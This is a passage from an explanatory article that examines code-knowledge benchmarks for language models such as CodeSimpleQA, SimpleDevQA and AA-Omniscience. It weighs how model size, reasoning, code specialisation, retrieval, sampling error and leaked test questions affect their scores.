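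Most models scored higher on CodeSimpleQA in Chinese than in English. Yang and colleagues suggest that differences in training data are responsible. But the Chinese and English questions are not translations of each other, so the Chinese ones may be easier. Llama-3.1-8B, an American model, also did slightly better in Chinese, which fits this explanation.

On the English questions, every model that Yang and colleagues list scored lower on software engineering than it did overall, although they write that models are strong on databases, web technologies and software engineering. GPT-5, for example, scored 62.9 overall, 58.0 on software engineering and 48.8 on databases. Software engineering is one of the benchmark's larger domains, with 180 questions across both languages.

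### Size

Larger models store more facts. The Qwen2.5 family shows this clearly, because its general models come in seven sizes from the same developer and generation. Their F-scores on the English part of CodeSimpleQA were:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 11.0 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 38.9 |

Yang and colleagues fitted curves of the form

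score = a × ln(parameters) + b

to a wider range of models, and the curves matched the data closely (R² of about 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). In such a curve, every doubling of size adds the same number of points. For Qwen2.5 it adds about four. Gains therefore become steadily more expensive, since four points cost half a billion extra parameters at the bottom of the range and 72 billion at the top. On SimpleDevQA, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 5 points.

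Size is not everything, however. Qwen3-4B, from the next generation, scored 26.0 in English, almost as much as the 14-billion-parameter model in the table.

Model size also affects caution much less than it affects accuracy. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In their launch article, they cite Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had a higher net score than larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51 percent. This pattern is expected if accuracy depends mainly on how many facts a model can store and declining to answer depends mainly on how its developers trained it.

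### Reasoning before answering

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. This can help a model recall a fact it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from Wikipedia. It may also help a model rule out wrong candidates. But if a question asks which method Android calls when a stopped screen restarts, reasoning can't supply the name if the model never stored it.

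Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning consistently improves scores on CodeSimpleQA. They base this on curves fitted to many models. A more direct test is to compare models that differ mainly in whether they reason. Their tables contain four such pairs, and this is how many points reasoning added to the F-score:

| Pair | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with and without reasoning | +1.9 | −0.7 |
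| Qwen3-235B, Thinking and Instruct versions | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking and Instruct versions | +4.4 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −1.4 | +5.5 |

Reasoning helped in only five of the eight comparisons. The average gain was 1.3 points, less than the gain from doubling model size.

Reasoning looks more helpful on SimpleDevQA than on CodeSimpleQA. The two best models on SimpleDevQA both reason, and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 14 points more than DeepSeek-V3. It is unclear why the gap between these two models is so much smaller on CodeSimpleQA. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, raising Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from high to the maximum increased its accuracy only from 77 to 79 percent. Extra reasoning therefore helped little when the model was already doing a lot, but this comparison doesn't show how it would score with no reasoning.

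Sampling many answers is another way to spend more computation on a question. Yang and colleagues asked models each question up to 100 times and counted it as solved if any answer was right, a measure called pass@k. Scores rose quickly over the first 10 to 20 attempts and then levelled off. Models can evidently sometimes give the right answer to many questions they usually get wrong. But a developer who doesn't already know the answer can't pick the right one from 20 candidates, so pass@k measures what a model might be able to recall rather than how reliable it is. It also gives credit for lucky guesses, which are common when a question has only a few plausible answers.

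### Specialisation in code

*From Conversation to Evaluation* concludes that models specialised in code generally do better than general models of similar size. The evidence is more mixed than that. On both benchmarks, the specialised versions of Qwen2.5 beat the general ones, and the specialised version of Qwen3 lost:

| Gain from specialisation | CodeSimpleQA, English | SimpleDevQA |
|---|---|---|
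| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +2.1 | +12.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | −3.4 | −5.4 |

The gain of 12.8 points looks doubtful. In the SimpleDevQA results, the specialised Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters have the same F-score, and their shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers differ by at most 0.1 points. On CodeSimpleQA, the larger model is ahead by 9 points in English and 12 in Chinese. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a row of the table by mistake.

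The reversal with Qwen3 is more credible because two teams found it independently. It is possibly because developers now train specialised models mainly to work as agents that edit files and run tests, which may not teach them many more facts about libraries. This is a guess, since there is only one model from that generation. A programmer choosing a model for factual questions has no good reason to assume that a "Coder" model knows more.

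### Looking answers up

Retrieval improved scores more than any of the other changes. For SimpleDevQA, the researchers gave six models web pages found through Google, and all six improved:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 51 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56 | 60 |
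| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68 | 72 |

*From Conversation to Evaluation* reports an average improvement of 11.3 percent, but the figures in its chart imply a gain of about 13 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25 percent.

Retrieval mostly helped the weaker models. It narrowed Qwen2.5-7B's gap with GPT-3.5-Turbo from 23 points to about 4. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception. With search, it scored 8 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B, even though it is by far the largest open model in the table. Its long replies may be one reason, since they leave more room for contradictions, and SimpleDevQA counts a contradiction as an error even if it is corrected.

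These gains probably overstate how much search would help a working developer. The researchers created the questions from pages that Google had returned for related queries, then used Google again to help the models answer, so the search had a good chance of finding the page a question came from.

Yang and colleagues ran a smaller test on CodeSimpleQA, with 100 questions about facts from before 2024 and 100 about later ones. They compared a system using retrieval with their own trained model:

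| | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Trained model, without retrieval | 42.0 | 24.0 |

The trained model scored 18 points lower on newer facts than on older ones, while the system with retrieval did about equally well on both. Even with only 100 questions in each group, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. It is also easy to explain, since a model has had less opportunity to learn a recent fact, while a search engine can find it as soon as someone publishes it.

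Yang and colleagues conclude from this that retrieval is better for documentation that changes often and training is better for stable concepts. Their figures support only the first claim, because retrieval was also 29 points ahead on the older facts. The case for training is that the model answers faster and doesn't depend on the quality of an outside collection of documents.

Even with retrieval, about 30 percent of the questions did not get a right answer. This may be partly because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that doesn't know what the acronym means might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

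### Factual knowledge and writing code

The SimpleDevQA team found a link between factual answers and HumanEval results across 14 models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored near the top on both benchmarks. *From Conversation to Evaluation* calls the relationship strong but gives no correlation coefficient.

The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, solved nearly 80 percent of the HumanEval tasks on its first attempt but had an F-score of only 45 on SimpleDevQA. This gap is less surprising given that HumanEval asks for short, self-contained Python functions, such as one that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. Even a small model with little room for facts can write these with loops and a few common functions. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its tasks and solutions during training.

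More demanding programming benchmarks might be more closely linked to factual knowledge, because work on a real project involves many libraries. In October 2026, the same model led both AA-Omniscience v1.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and graders score each change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent on FrontierCode. One shared leader is weak evidence for or against a link, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out complex tasks by typing commands.

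Other results suggest that recall is a partly separate ability. HLE-Diamond consists of 1,000 difficult academic questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 scored 58 percent and Astra scored 50 percent. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had high scores on general benchmarks but poor net scores, while the older Llama 3.1 405B had low general scores but a good net score. A developer can't safely infer how reliable a model's facts are from how well it writes code or solves problems.

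### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 782 questions and a score near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 3.5 points either way. This treats the F-score as the share of right answers, which is a close approximation for models that rarely decline to answer.

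On the English part of CodeSimpleQA, GPT-5 scored 1.7 points higher than o3, which is well within the margin of error. Because both models answered the same questions, the choice of questions affects both scores, and the margin for the difference between them is smaller than their separate margins suggest. If exactly one of the models was right on 30 percent of the questions, that margin would be about 3.8 points. GPT-5's lead in English could therefore be chance, but its 5.1-point lead in Chinese probably isn't.

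SimpleDevQA has 2,740 difficult questions, which reduces the margin of error for a single score to just under 2 points. The 1.9-point gap between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is borderline. For Claude Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the margin is about 2.4 points.

Repeating a test does not reduce this kind of error. In Jackson and colleagues' ten repeated runs, the standard deviation was below 0.005, presumably half a point on the scale from −100 to 100. This standard deviation measures only how much a model's replies to the same questions vary.

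Sampling error matters most for CodeSimpleQA's smaller domains. Theory of computation has 11 questions, and only two of them must be in English, because nearly all the English scores are 0, 50 or 100. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small model, scored 100 on those two, and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning scored 0. Yang and colleagues nevertheless list theory of computation among the domains that challenge the top models. Even a score on all 11 questions would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points.

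### Leaked questions

Scores can also be too high if a model's training text contains the benchmark's own questions and answers. The model may then do better on those facts than on equally obscure ones outside the benchmark, so its score is no longer a good measure of the rest of its knowledge. Training on documentation that contains the answers is not a problem, because these benchmarks are meant to test recall of the training text.

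Training on the benchmark questions is unlikely to have affected the published results for CodeSimpleQA and SimpleDevQA much, because nearly all the models tested came out before the questions did. It is a greater concern for newer models, since the SimpleDevQA team has released its questions and answers on GitHub, which many language model developers use as a source of training text. If a model from 2026 scores 90 percent on SimpleDevQA, some of the improvement might come from having seen the answers in training.

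Yang and colleagues trained their own model on 66.9 million pairs from the same kinds of source as CodeSimpleQA's questions. Their section on building the training data doesn't mention removing pairs that match a test question, and with so many pairs, some close matches are likely. Part of the model's improvement may therefore come from training on slightly reworded test questions.

Keeping questions private makes it less likely that models will be trained on them, but doesn't rule it out, because Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to other companies' servers to test their models. Version 1.1 drops the old public questions, so models trained on them gain no direct advantage. When the new version came out, models scored almost the same on its public and private questions. No model could have trained on questions that had only just become public, so these scores can't show whether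 leakage affects results, but they provide a baseline for later comparisons. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be the most likely reason.
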